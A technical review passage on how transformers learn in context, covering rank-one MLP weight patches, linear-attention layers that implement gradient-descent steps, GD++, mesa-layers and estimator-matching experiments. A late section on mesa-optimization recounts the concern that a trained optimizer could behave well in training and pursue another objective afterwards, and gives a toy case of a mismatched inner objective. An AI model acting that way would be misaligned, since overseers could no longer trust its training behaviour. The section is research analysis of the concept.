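Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, whose latest revision dates from June 2026, keep the softmax and move the effect of the context into the MLP that follows attention. Let A(x) be the output of the attention layer for the query alone and A(C, x) its output when the context C comes first. The MLP multiplies this vector by its first matrix W, adds a constant vector b (a bias) and applies further operations f. Leaving out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the block's output with context is

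f(W A(C, x) + b).

To get the same output without the context, W needs a change ΔW such that (W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x). Writing δ for the difference A(C, x) − A(x), this means ΔW A(x) = Wδ. One solution is

ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

When ΔW multiplies A(x), the product A(x)ᵀA(x) cancels ‖A(x)‖² and leaves Wδ. The formula works whenever A(x) is not zero. ΔW has rank one because it is a single outer product.

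For example, take W = [2, 0 ; 1, 1], A(x) = (1, 2) and A(C, x) = (3, 1). Then δ = (2, −1), Wδ = (4, 1) and ‖A(x)‖² = 5, so

ΔW = [0.8, 1.6 ; 0.2, 0.4].

With the context, the first matrix produces W A(C, x) = (6, 4). Without it, the updated matrix W + ΔW produces W A(x) + ΔW A(x) = (2, 3) + (4, 1) = (6, 4). The rest of the MLP receives the same numbers either way, so it gives the same output.

With skip connections, the MLP's final bias must also change, by δ. In a stack of blocks, each block gets its own patch. Dherin and colleagues contrast this with an earlier proof that, for linear attention, a prompt cannot be converted exactly into the attention matrices without adding new parameters. An exact patch to the MLP does exist, but it depends on the query.

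In the example, if another query has A(x′) = (2, −1) and the context shifts it by the same δ, the correct result is W(4, −2) = (8, 2). But (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so the ΔW computed for the first query maps it to zero, and the patched matrix gives (4, 1), as if there were no context. Dherin and colleagues prove that the update never changes W's effect on vectors perpendicular to A(x), and they call it "conservative" for this reason. This is useful for editing one fact without disturbing others, but a model that has learned a task from demonstrations should be able to apply it to new queries, including very different ones.

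ΔW_ICL in the dual form does not have this problem, because with linear attention the same matrix works for every query vector. Dai and colleagues have to drop the softmax to get that matrix. Dherin and colleagues keep the softmax and their result is exact, but their weight change can't be reused across queries.

### From successive patches to gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues connect their patches to gradient descent by adding the context tokens c₁, c₂, … one at a time and computing the patch after each. This gives a sequence of matrices W₀, W₁, W₂, …, in which successive members differ by

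Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ = W₀ (A(c₁, …, cᵢ₊₁, x) − A(c₁, …, cᵢ, x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

They write the change above as a gradient step with learning rate h = 1/‖A(x)‖². Dividing the change by −h gives a matrix Δᵢ. The loss for step i multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of Δᵢ and adds up the products, so its gradient with respect to W is Δᵢ.

Each token therefore has its own loss, whose coefficients come from the change that the step is supposed to produce. Any sequence can be written as gradient descent in this way. For example, the numbers 5, 2, 9 are gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss 3W and then on −7W. None of these losses measures how well anything fits the demonstrations. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the construction to newer models and argue from it that the updates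 are "not merely algebraic rearrangements". The construction can't show that, because every sequence of updates has such losses.

The evidence has to come from experiments instead. Dherin and colleagues tested transformers trained on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs. In a ten-layer model, the outputs with context matched those with patched weights to about one part in a million, which confirms that the algebra and the code are correct.

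A more informative test compared the patches with real fine-tuning of the MLP matrix in a trained one-layer transformer, using the demonstrations one by one. Fine-tuning and the implicit patches reduced the test error in similar ways, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. The algebra does not guarantee these results, so they are some evidence that the patches produce useful learning in this small model. However, both kinds of update are built from outer products whose row vector is an attention output, which may account for part of the similarity. Repeating the comparison in an untrained transformer would show how much.

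Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running summary. With attention, later tokens changed the patch less and less, while with the recurrent network the changes never settled. They suggest that this is one reason recurrent networks learn poorly in context. But softmax attention averages over the tokens, so the hundredth token will usually have little influence regardless of what the layer has learned.

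### Newer models, and a new patch for every token

Language models such as Gemma and Llama have no biases in their MLPs, so other parameters have to produce the change δ from the skip connection. For Llama, Goldwaser and colleagues use a rank-one change to the MLP's last matrix. For Gemma, they change the learned scale that multiplies each entry of the MLP's output after normalisation. In general, an exact patch exists if the parameters at the start of the MLP can compensate for any change in its input and those at the end can produce any change in its output. Most current designs meet this condition, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of several MLPs. The condition fails if the block ends with a normalisation whose scale is fixed, because the length of the output then has an upper limit.

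They tested the result on Gemma 3, with one billion weights, using prompts such as a request for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. The procedure runs the original model with the prompt and records the output of every layer. It then removes the prompt and computes patches, layer by layer, that reproduce the recorded outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the original every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, the two agreed 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. The method also worked for a prompt with an image and for another language model, Falcon.

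The procedure computes new patches for each token of the answer, and these incorporate the effects of both the prompt and everything generated so far. It must also run the model with the prompt before it can compute any patch. The patches therefore record the context's effect on the activations but don't independently explain how the model produced that effect.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the formula to every position in the sequence, to later blocks and to the usual placement of layer normalisation. Each position requires a different update. They checked the formula on a five-layer regression model at several stages of training and found close agreement. For a given prompt, the pattern of similarities between the updates at different positions was much the same in every block. The last token's updates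 were not consistently related across blocks, but there was little reason to expect them to be, since each block has its own MLP matrix.

Their most general version also shows how little the formula depends on context. For any vectors g and f from any source, with f not zero, adding W(g − f)fᵀ/‖f‖² to the matrix W makes its output for f equal to its previous output for g.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a single patch that works for many queries. They recorded the token-specific differences on a set of examples and fitted one fixed patch to them by least squares. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy with the prompt and its accuracy with the fixed patch instead of the prompt.

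| Task | With prompt | With fixed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

On the invented pairs, accuracy fell considerably when the question was worded differently from the one used to compute the patch. Still, for some tasks a reusable change of weights nearly reproduces the effect of the prompt. But Mazzawi and colleagues found these changes outside the model, by running ridge regression repeatedly over batches of examples, so the results do not show that the forward pass constructs anything similar.

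### What an identity can explain

Transformers acquire in-context learning through training. One with random weights does not start translating after two examples, but the rank-one formula still describes the effect of its context as a small change in the MLP. The formula also holds when a trained model reads irrelevant text or misleading demonstrations. It therefore cannot explain why some transformers learn in context and others don't. The difference must lie in the δ that attention produces, which the formula takes as an input. An explanation of in-context learning would have to show why training leads attention to produce a δ that reduces the error on a new task.

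Whoever derives the patch also chooses where to put it. In GPT-J, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP does not receive the output of attention from the same block. Goldwaser and colleagues still derive an exact patch that puts the whole effect of attention into the MLP. They note that in theory a patch to the final layer alone could reproduce the effect of the entire context, although this is numerically unstable. These patches are as exact as the others, but they clearly don't identify the part of the model that does the learning.

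*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit low-rank update among the explanations of in-context learning, next to Bayesian inference, induction heads, gradient descent and ridge regression. This grouping is misleading because each of the other explanations could be false of a particular model. A model has a low-rank update whether it runs ridge regression internally or only copies from its prompt. The formula applies to pretrained language models, but it doesn't specify an estimator or the model's internal steps, so it supports none of the three claims about in-context learning. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the equivalence does not show that a transformer executes this learning algorithm, and they present the framework as a way to describe the effect of context on each token.

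Dherin and colleagues see their theory's generality as an advantage. Earlier theories required linear attention, a single head or specially formatted prompts, and theirs requires none of these. They infer that in-context learning depends less on the details of attention than on an ordinary network's ability to convert a change in its input into a change in its weights. They add that the architecture still matters, because some layers produce more useful updates than others.

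They also see a link to methods for altering a model's behaviour. One method changes a stored fact through a rank-one edit to an MLP matrix, and another adds a "steering vector" to the activations. The patch for a block with skip connections contains a change of each kind. People usually build steering vectors by averaging the difference in activations between contrasting prompts. Mazzawi and colleagues make part of the link precise by showing that this average is the best fixed substitute, in the least-squares sense, for the token-specific vectors. That result is useful whether or not in-context learning resembles gradient descent.

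The patches also express the effect of a prompt as a change to a weight matrix, just as fine-tuning changes weights, so researchers can compare the two directly. Dherin and colleagues made this comparison for one layer trained on regression, and Innocenti and Achour suggest analysing the updates in models trained on language.

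## What linear-attention models learn when trained on regression

Linear self-attention can perform gradient descent when its weights are set by hand. To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained small linear-attention models on regression prompts and compared them with their hand-built model.

### A single trained layer

The main experiments use ten-dimensional inputs and ten demonstrations per prompt. Each input coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, the hidden weight vector is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and there is no noise. The model is a single head of linear self-attention, and its tokens already combine x and y. Training uses new prompts at every step and penalises only the squared error on the query.

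The comparison model is the layer from Proposition 1 with w₀ = 0, so its only free parameter is the learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the rate with the lowest average error on 10,000 tasks, without reference to the trained layer. They then compared the two layers' predictions on 10,000 validation tasks, along with their sensitivities, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query input. Each layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its sensitivity is its implicit weight vector, and if the sensitivities match on a task, the predictions match for every query. After training, the layers matched almost perfectly on both measures.

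The products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V also had the same pattern in the trained layer as in the constructed one, after correction for a constant factor that can move between them without changing the output. W_KᵀW_Q was close to the identity on the x-part and to zero elsewhere. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer with the same loss as either. This is about as direct as evidence on internal steps can be for a network with a single linear layer.

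The layer matches gradient descent only when the training tasks are varied enough. It did not align with gradient descent when training reused a very small fixed set of tasks (the smallest set had 128), but the alignment was almost perfect with more than 2,048 tasks.

Von Oswald and colleagues also widened the range of the inputs, enlarged the hidden weights, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The trained layer and the gradient step still had nearly equal losses, even where both did badly. The losses have to match once the weights agree, so the tests are more useful for showing a limitation that the two share. The learning rate suits the training range, and a single step overshoots when the inputs are larger.

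The researchers also applied the trained layer and the constructed gradient-descent layer repeatedly to their own outputs, although training had used the trained layer only once. Both soon diverged, because the best learning rate for one step is too high for many. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, both layers reduced the loss steadily over 50 steps, and their loss curves matched. The trained layer must therefore correct the targets of the demonstrations as well as the query's, as Proposition 1 requires.

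Training did not reward this directly. The loss depends only on the query token, whose y-part starts at zero, so no training signal reaches the weights that would use a token's y-part in its query vector or those that would alter its x-part. These weights stay near their starting values, which were tiny in the experiments. With larger starting values, a layer could predict just as well and still fail when applied repeatedly.

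### The best that one layer can do

Three papers from 2023 explain the one-layer result mathematically: *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues) and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett). They use Gaussian inputs instead of uniform ones, with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ, which gives each coordinate's variance and how the coordinates vary together. The hidden weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution, and for now there is no noise.

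The output of a linear layer depends on the demonstrations only through three sums:

Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and Σᵢ yᵢ².

The prediction is a weighted combination of the entries of these sums, multiplied by the query input. Exact least squares requires the inverse of the first sum, which no such combination can produce. A single layer therefore can't compute ordinary least squares or ridge regression.

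The best available combination follows from a symmetry. Reversing the sign of w reverses every output in the prompt and also the correct answer. Only Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ changes sign with them. The other two sums are the same for w and −w, which are equally likely, so they carry no information about the sign of the answer, and giving them any weight can only add error. The best layer therefore predicts

ŷ = (B Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) · x

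for some fixed matrix B.

It remains to find the B that brings B Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ closest to w on average, which is itself a least-squares problem. With Xᵀy as shorthand for Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the solution is the average of w(Xᵀy)ᵀ times the inverse of the average of (Xᵀy)(Xᵀy)ᵀ. For Gaussian inputs, the first average is NΛ and the second is N(N + 1)Λ² + N tr(Λ)Λ, where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances. This gives B = Γ⁻¹/N, with

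Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I.

The prediction, x · Γ⁻¹ (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, is what one step of preconditioned gradient descent from w = 0 gives, where a fixed matrix (here Γ⁻¹) rescales the gradient before the step. Zhang and colleagues state the formula in this form, and Ahn and colleagues give the same one in different notation.

As the number of demonstrations grows, Γ approaches Λ, and the preconditioner divides the gradient in each direction by the variance in that direction. When there are few demonstrations, the extra terms in Γ make the step smaller. For example, with ten demonstrations and two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 4 and 1, the diagonal entries of Γ are 4.9 and 1.6. The layer then multiplies the gradient by 0.20 in the first direction and 0.63 in the second, whereas plain gradient descent would use the same factor for both.

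For standard Gaussian inputs with d = N = 10, Λ is the identity and tr(Λ) is 10, so Γ = (1.1 + 1) I = 2.1 I. The preconditioner is now just a number, and the layer performs a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1/2.1, or about 0.48. Compared with a model that always answers zero, a step with learning rate η has an expected squared error of

1 − 2η + 2.1η².

With the best learning rate, the best possible layer still leaves 52% of the error from answering zero. Ordinary least squares would have no error, because ten noiseless demonstrations determine ten weights. A learning rate of 1, which would be optimal for an infinitely long prompt, gives 10% more error than answering zero.

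Noise shortens the step further. In the example without noise, each product yᵢxᵢ has a weight of 1/21. With noise of variance σ², the more general formula in *One Step of Gradient Descent* works out to 1/(N + d + 1 + σ²), so a variance of 1 lowers the weight to 1/22, as one more input dimension would.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

The argument assumes that the hidden weights are distributed symmetrically around zero and that the demonstrations are independent. The exact form of Γ also requires Gaussian inputs. The preconditioner depends on the distribution of the weights too. *One Step of Gradient Descent* assumes weights with covariance Λ⁻¹, and the best preconditioner is then a multiple of Λ⁻¹.

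The result depends less on the targets being linear. The same paper also covers outputs from a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights, provided that rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the outputs leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. The best layer still takes one gradient step on the linear regression loss, perhaps with a different learning rate. Random quadratic functions without linear terms satisfy this condition, but no linear predictor helps with them, so the optimal learning rate is zero. In such cases the theorem describes the limits of the layer more than how well the algorithm suits the task.

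Training does not necessarily reach an optimal setting, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it does under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited training prompts. Their starting weights already have zeros in every block where the final weights do. The proof therefore shows how training finds the right preconditioner, but it assumes the separate roles of x and y from the start. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments began without that pattern of zeros, and training still produced it.

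The preconditioner is fixed after training, so it doesn't adjust to changes in input size or prompt length. If the inputs double in size, the sums of products quadruple, and in the example with d = N = 10 the error becomes nearly five times that of always answering zero. Zhang and colleagues found that the linear layer still failed in this way after training on prompts with varied covariances, although larger transformers with softmax did better. Longer prompts don't eliminate the error. A layer trained on ten demonstrations still uses a learning rate of 0.48 when given a million, so its error is about 27% of that of always answering zero.

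Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, dropped the assumption of independent demonstrations, which is unrealistic for text. They analysed linear attention when the number of dimensions and the length of the prompt are both large. If the inputs are weakly correlated with each other but not with the query, a prompt of length ℓ is worth only

(1 + ρ) ℓ / (k₂ + ρ)

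independent demonstrations. Here ρ is the noise variance, and k₂ is the sum of an input's squared correlations with all the inputs in the prompt, itself included, averaged over the prompt. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbours and halves with each further position, k₂ is about 1.67, and 100 noiseless demonstrations are worth 60. When the query is correlated with the demonstrations too, the error falls, but much less for linear attention than for softmax attention. Conclusions from linear models may therefore transfer poorly to ordinary transformers on sequential data.

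### What one gradient step amounts to

The derivation of Γ solves for the best linear estimate of w from the vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with no reference to a gradient. The result has the form of a preconditioned gradient step from zero, which can equally be called kernel smoothing.

One step of gradient descent from zero is the same as an update by Hebbian learning, a rule from neuroscience that strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) reports that a trained linear layer performs one step of gradient descent. Following earlier work, it also describes linear self-attention as a Hebbian rule that adds up products of values and keys.

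Gradient descent differs from a Hebbian rule in its use of errors. A gradient step multiplies each input by the error w · xᵢ − yᵢ, but at w = 0 this is only −yᵢ, so a first step from there does not compare a prediction with a target. If the demonstration (1, 2) is repeated, a Hebbian rule adds the same amount to the weight each time, and the weight grows without limit. Gradient descent adds less each time because the prediction gets closer to 2.

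The experiment that applied the layer repeatedly distinguishes the two rules, because the corrections shrank as the errors did. But the layer was not trained to be used this way, so the result reveals a property of the layer rather than how the one-layer model makes its predictions. Models trained with several layers are a better test.

### Deeper models and GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped model, which applies one layer twice with the same weights, and a model with five separate layers. They did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent, respectively. Early in training, the models' implicit weights were close to those of gradient descent, but they later diverged from them.

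The improvement came from changes to the inputs. The layer in Proposition 1 leaves the x-part of every token alone, while the trained layers also replace each input, including the query's, with

(I − γXᵀX) x

where XᵀX is the sum Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and γ is a small positive number. Von Oswald and colleagues named the combination of this transformation with a gradient step GD++. One head can do both at once. Its value matrix passes on a copy of x along with the error, and the projection P multiplies the copy by −γ.

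The transformation helps because gradient descent is slow when XᵀX stretches some directions much more than others. The most stretched direction limits the learning rate, so the error in the other directions shrinks slowly. If the eigenvalues (the stretching factors) are 4 and 1, the best fixed learning rate leaves 60% of the weight error after each step. GD++ changes an eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.44 and 0.81, and the next step leaves 28% of the error at the best learning rate.

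The trained models' values of γ are consistent with this explanation. For prompts of 25 demonstrations, a looped model learned γ = 0.099. The eigenvalues across 10,000 tasks ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80, and the formula above reduces that ratio to about 16.

To match the looped model with GD++, von Oswald and colleagues set two numbers, η and γ. For the five-layer model, they set one of each per layer, only ten numbers for a network with more than 2,000 weights. They tuned these numbers by training GD++ on the regression tasks, so the agreement did not come from fitting GD++ to the transformer. Looped models with ten layers also matched GD++, and a twelve-layer model with MLPs and four linear-attention heads per layer came close.

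The evidence about internal steps is stronger for the looped models, where averaging the trained weights with those of a GD++ construction again left the loss unchanged. With five separate layers, the averaging failed for most random starting points. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that their correction for scale was too simple, since scaling in one layer can compensate for scaling in another. That is plausible, but the evidence for the five-layer model still comes mostly from its outputs, and the match became worse for inputs far outside the training range.

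GD++ is also less like ordinary gradient descent than its name suggests. After k plain gradient steps, the remaining error in a direction with eigenvalue λ is a polynomial in λ of degree k. Adding momentum or varying the learning rate doesn't raise the degree, because each step uses XᵀX only once. Under GD++, each layer replaces the eigenvalue with a cubic function of its previous value, so the eigenvalue's degree in λ triples. After five layers, the error's degree reaches 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121, compared with 5 after five plain steps. Unlike a Hebbian rule, the deep linear model does work from errors, but it changes the regression problem at each layer while solving it.

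Theory explains these models only in part. Ahn and colleagues studied weights restricted to the block pattern of GD++, with gradient steps that may also be preconditioned. Within this family, they prove that solutions of the GD++ type come arbitrarily close to a critical point, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. This point may or may not be a minimum, and they show that the loss can have several such points. In their experiments, three-layer models with five-dimensional inputs approached the predicted form and a loss near zero. The gradient steps also grew from the first layer to the last, as expected if the transformation makes the problem easier from layer to layer.

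For two layers they prove that the best solution is gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate, but only if the layers cannot change the inputs and the preconditioners are symmetric matrices. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) shows that the symmetry condition can rule out the best solution when layers share their weights. For a looped two-layer model in two dimensions, the best preconditioner is diagonal when prompts have fewer than 15 demonstrations. With 15 or more, it gains a skew-symmetric part, so it rotates the gradient as well as rescaling it. Preconditioned gradient descent normally uses a symmetric matrix, so this solution fits the term only loosely, even though it is close to the original construction.

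### Training on next-element prediction

The models discussed so far were trained on prompts with a marked query, with a loss only on the answer to that query. In their later paper, von Oswald and colleagues moved closer to language modelling by training models to predict each next element of a sequence. In the simplest version, each element is a vector, and the next is that vector multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence has its own random matrix, so a model has to infer it from the elements so far. Each pair of neighbours acts as a demonstration, with the earlier element as input and the later one as output.

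When each token contained both the current and the previous element, a single layer of linear attention again learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. The construction was visible in the layer's weights, and a gradient step with a fitted learning rate and fitted starting weights for the implicit model reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

The six-layer network was harder to interpret. Its trained matrices consisted largely of scaled identity blocks, and von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16 with almost no loss in performance. But they found the resulting formula "convoluted" and could not connect it exactly to an algorithm they had derived. The compression shows that the network has a simple structure, but not that it implements gradient descent.

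The algorithm they had in mind differs from a stack of gradient steps, which a causal mask turns into a slower and biased method. Their Proposition 2 uses most of the layers to approximate

(Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s

for the current element s, and then takes a single gradient step, which on this transformed input gives the ridge regression answer. Linear probes could recover both this vector and the next element more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the network reduces the prediction error and improves the conditioning of the problem at the same time, much as GD++ does.

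The evidence comes from probes and a comparison of errors. The probes can't show that the network uses the information they find. In the comparison, k steps of Proposition 2, tuned to perform as well as possible, had nearly the same average error as a k-layer model at every position in the sequence. This comparison is weaker than the single-layer one, because two methods with equal average errors may still make different predictions. The paper reports similar patterns in standard softmax transformers.

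### Layers that solve the regression outright

If a deep model approaches the least-squares solution over many layers, a layer that computes it exactly should need less depth. Von Oswald and colleagues built one, the mesa-layer. At each position, it finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + (1/2λ) ‖Φ‖²

over the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ so far, and applies Φ to the current query vector. This is ridge regression from keys to values, and the layer updates its solution with the Sherman–Morrison formula. Between it and linear attention is DeltaNet, an earlier design that takes one gradient step on each new pair of key and value.

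The running example shows the difference. The keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query vector is 3.

| Layer | Effect of each new pair | Final weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, scaled by 0.1 | Adds 0.1 × value × key | 1 | 3 |
| DeltaNet, learning rate 0.2 | Adds 0.2 × error × key | 1.68 | 5.04 |
| Mesa-layer, λ = 1 | Solves the ridge regression again | 1.67 | 5 |

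On the sequences above, one mesa-layer did better than six layers of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues treat such gains as a test of their hypothesis. They reason that if transformers already approximate least squares, a layer that computes it exactly should help. The test is weak because least squares is close to the ideal method for these sequences, so a layer that computes it would do well whatever algorithm ordinary transformers use.

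*MesaNet* (2025) tests the mesa-layer on language, which is a harder test because nobody knows in advance that regression is the right method for it. On one group of four benchmarks, the model with mesa-layers averaged 40.6, DeltaNet 40.2 and a transformer 42.2. Solving the regression exactly therefore gained little over taking one gradient step per token, and the transformer still scored highest. Success with such layers would show that in-context regression is useful to build into a language model, but it wouldn't show that softmax transformers have learned to do it by themselves.

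### Whether these models are mesa-optimizers

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that training produces. They worried that its objective might differ from the training objective, so that a capable system could behave well in training and pursue something else afterwards.

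Von Oswald and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" more loosely than its original definition. Their first paper applies it to transformers that learn models by gradient descent in the forward pass, and their second uses it to stress that training produced the mechanism. The trained linear models fit the part of the original definition that requires the optimisation to arise from training. The mesa-layer does not, despite its name, because its designers built the optimisation into it.

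It is more doubtful that these models meet the requirement of internal search. A one-layer model evaluates a fixed formula without comparing candidates. A deep model improves an implicit model from layer to layer, which could count as a search through possible weight vectors. But no part of the network needs to calculate the loss that it reduces. The objective is implicit in the form of the updates, whereas Hubinger and colleagues meant one that the system represents explicitly.

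The second paper contains a small case of mismatched objectives. After training softmax models on the sequences described above, von Oswald and colleagues gave them ordinary regression prompts (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on). The models had learned to treat every pair of neighbours as input and output, so they correctly paired x₁ with y₁ but also paired y₁ with the unrelated x₂. Their error rose over the first few demonstrations before it fell, and explicit least squares on the same overlapping pairs showed the same rise. Adding a specially tuned separator token after each demonstration improved the predictions considerably.

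The inner objective thus suited the training data but was wrong for a new task, a failure with the same structure as the problem Hubinger and colleagues described. The stakes are much lower here, since the only result is a less accurate prediction. These models don't choose actions or make plans, and their implicit objective concerns only the current sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues present their system as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and leave open whether anything similar happens outside controlled settings.

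## Which estimator the predictions of full transformers match

Researchers could read the algorithm of a single linear-attention layer from its weights. This is much harder for full transformers, which have softmax attention and feed-forward layers, so most work on them starts from their predictions. Researchers give a trained model many regression prompts and look for a known estimator that makes the same predictions.

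The comparison only works on prompts where the candidate estimators give different predictions. For example, a prompt might contain two noiseless demonstrations, x = (2, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = 1. Then XᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and Xᵀy = (4, 1). The gradient step in the table starts from zero weights and uses a step size of 0.2 on half the summed squared error.

| Estimator | Weights | Query (1, 0) | Query (0, 1) | Query (5, −2) |
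|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| One gradient step | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

Only the query (0, 1) separates all three estimators. Ridge regression makes the same prediction as the gradient step for (1, 0) and the same prediction as least squares for (5, −2). Any two weight vectors give the same prediction for queries perpendicular to their difference, so a fair test averages over many random queries. If the inputs had a third coordinate that was zero in both demonstrations, all three estimators would give it a weight of zero, so varying it in the query would not help separate them.

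### Least squares in a GPT-2-style model

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the set-up that most later studies use. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million weights on noiseless linear functions of 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs. Each training prompt used a new function, and the model had to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the model's error was 0.02 with 20 pairs and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares has no error in both cases. The averaging estimator and a nearest-neighbour method did far worse than the transformer.

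Memorising the training functions can't explain this accuracy. Training covered 32 million weight vectors, but even using the best of them for each test prompt would give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 different weight vectors did almost as well as the original, although the best of those would give an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues also tested the trained transformer on prompts with noise added to the outputs. Its error rose to a peak at around 20 demonstrations and then fell again. Least squares is known to produce this peak, because a fit with as many weights as data points reproduces all the noise. A suitable ridge penalty would have reduced the peak, but it would not have improved predictions on the noiseless training data. Away from the peak, the transformer's error closely followed that of least squares.

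However, the estimator evidently depends on the functions used in training, and nothing in the architecture favours least squares. A transformer trained on functions with only 3 of the 20 weights non-zero had an error of 0.09 after ten demonstrations, much better than least squares and close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a method designed for such sparse weights. A transformer trained on random decision trees had an error of 0.12 after 100 demonstrations, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-fitting method.

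### Agreement, noise and depth

Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions directly, using eight-dimensional inputs. They measured the average squared difference between two methods' predictions and also the implicit linear weight difference. To compute the second measure, they fitted a linear function to each method's predictions on many extra queries and compared the fitted weights. The two measures are equal when the predictors are linear and the queries are standard Gaussian, so the weight comparison adds information only if the transformer's predictions are not linear in the query.

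On noiseless data, a 16-layer transformer differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of demonstrations. Nearest neighbours, one gradient step, one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights after each demonstration) and ridge regression with a noticeable penalty all matched the transformer less closely. The transformer still matched least squares with fewer than eight demonstrations, when the data alone do not determine the weights.

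Akyürek and colleagues then trained models on noisy outputs, varying both the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the hidden weights. In every condition, the ridge penalty that best reproduced the transformer's predictions was σ²/τ², the value that gives the lowest expected error. This is more impressive than the match with least squares, because the best-fitting penalty changed with the training data as theory requires.

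Smaller models behaved differently. On noiseless data, the predictions of a one-layer transformer were closest to those of a single gradient step, though still not close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues call these changes "algorithmic phase transitions". Widening the models had a similar effect. Predictions became ridge-like at a hidden size of about 16 for eight-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. The models therefore needed less memory than it would take to store the d-by-d matrix in the hand-built ridge construction.

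The phases don't necessarily involve a change of algorithm. The reference methods included one full gradient step but not several, so a model that took several steps would have been closest to a different method on the list. In the opening example, for instance, the weights after k gradient steps of size 0.2 are (1 − 0.2ᵏ, 1 − 0.8ᵏ). The table gives their squared distance from each of the three candidates.

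| Gradient steps | Weights | From one step | From ridge | From least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.36) | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 4 | (1.00, 0.59) | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 8 | (1.00, 0.83) | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Plain gradient descent, with one step per layer, would therefore pass through the same three phases at the same depths. The exact match in depth is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the order of the phases is expected, because gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most, and ridge regression shrinks the estimate most in the other directions. The depth results are compatible with a single iterative method that gets further in deeper models, but they don't single out gradient descent, since other iterative methods also approach least squares gradually.

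### Why training favours the Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible function before any data. It uses the demonstrations to update these probabilities to a posterior, and then averages the functions' predictions with the posterior probabilities as weights. This average, the posterior mean, is the ideal prediction under squared error. If m is the posterior mean for a given prompt, any other prediction ŷ has the expected error

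E[(ŷ − y)²] = (ŷ − m)² + Var(y)

where Var(y) is the uncertainty about y that remains after the demonstrations. No prediction can reduce the second term, and the first is zero only at ŷ = m. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards the posterior mean, with the training distribution as the prior, whatever happens inside the network.

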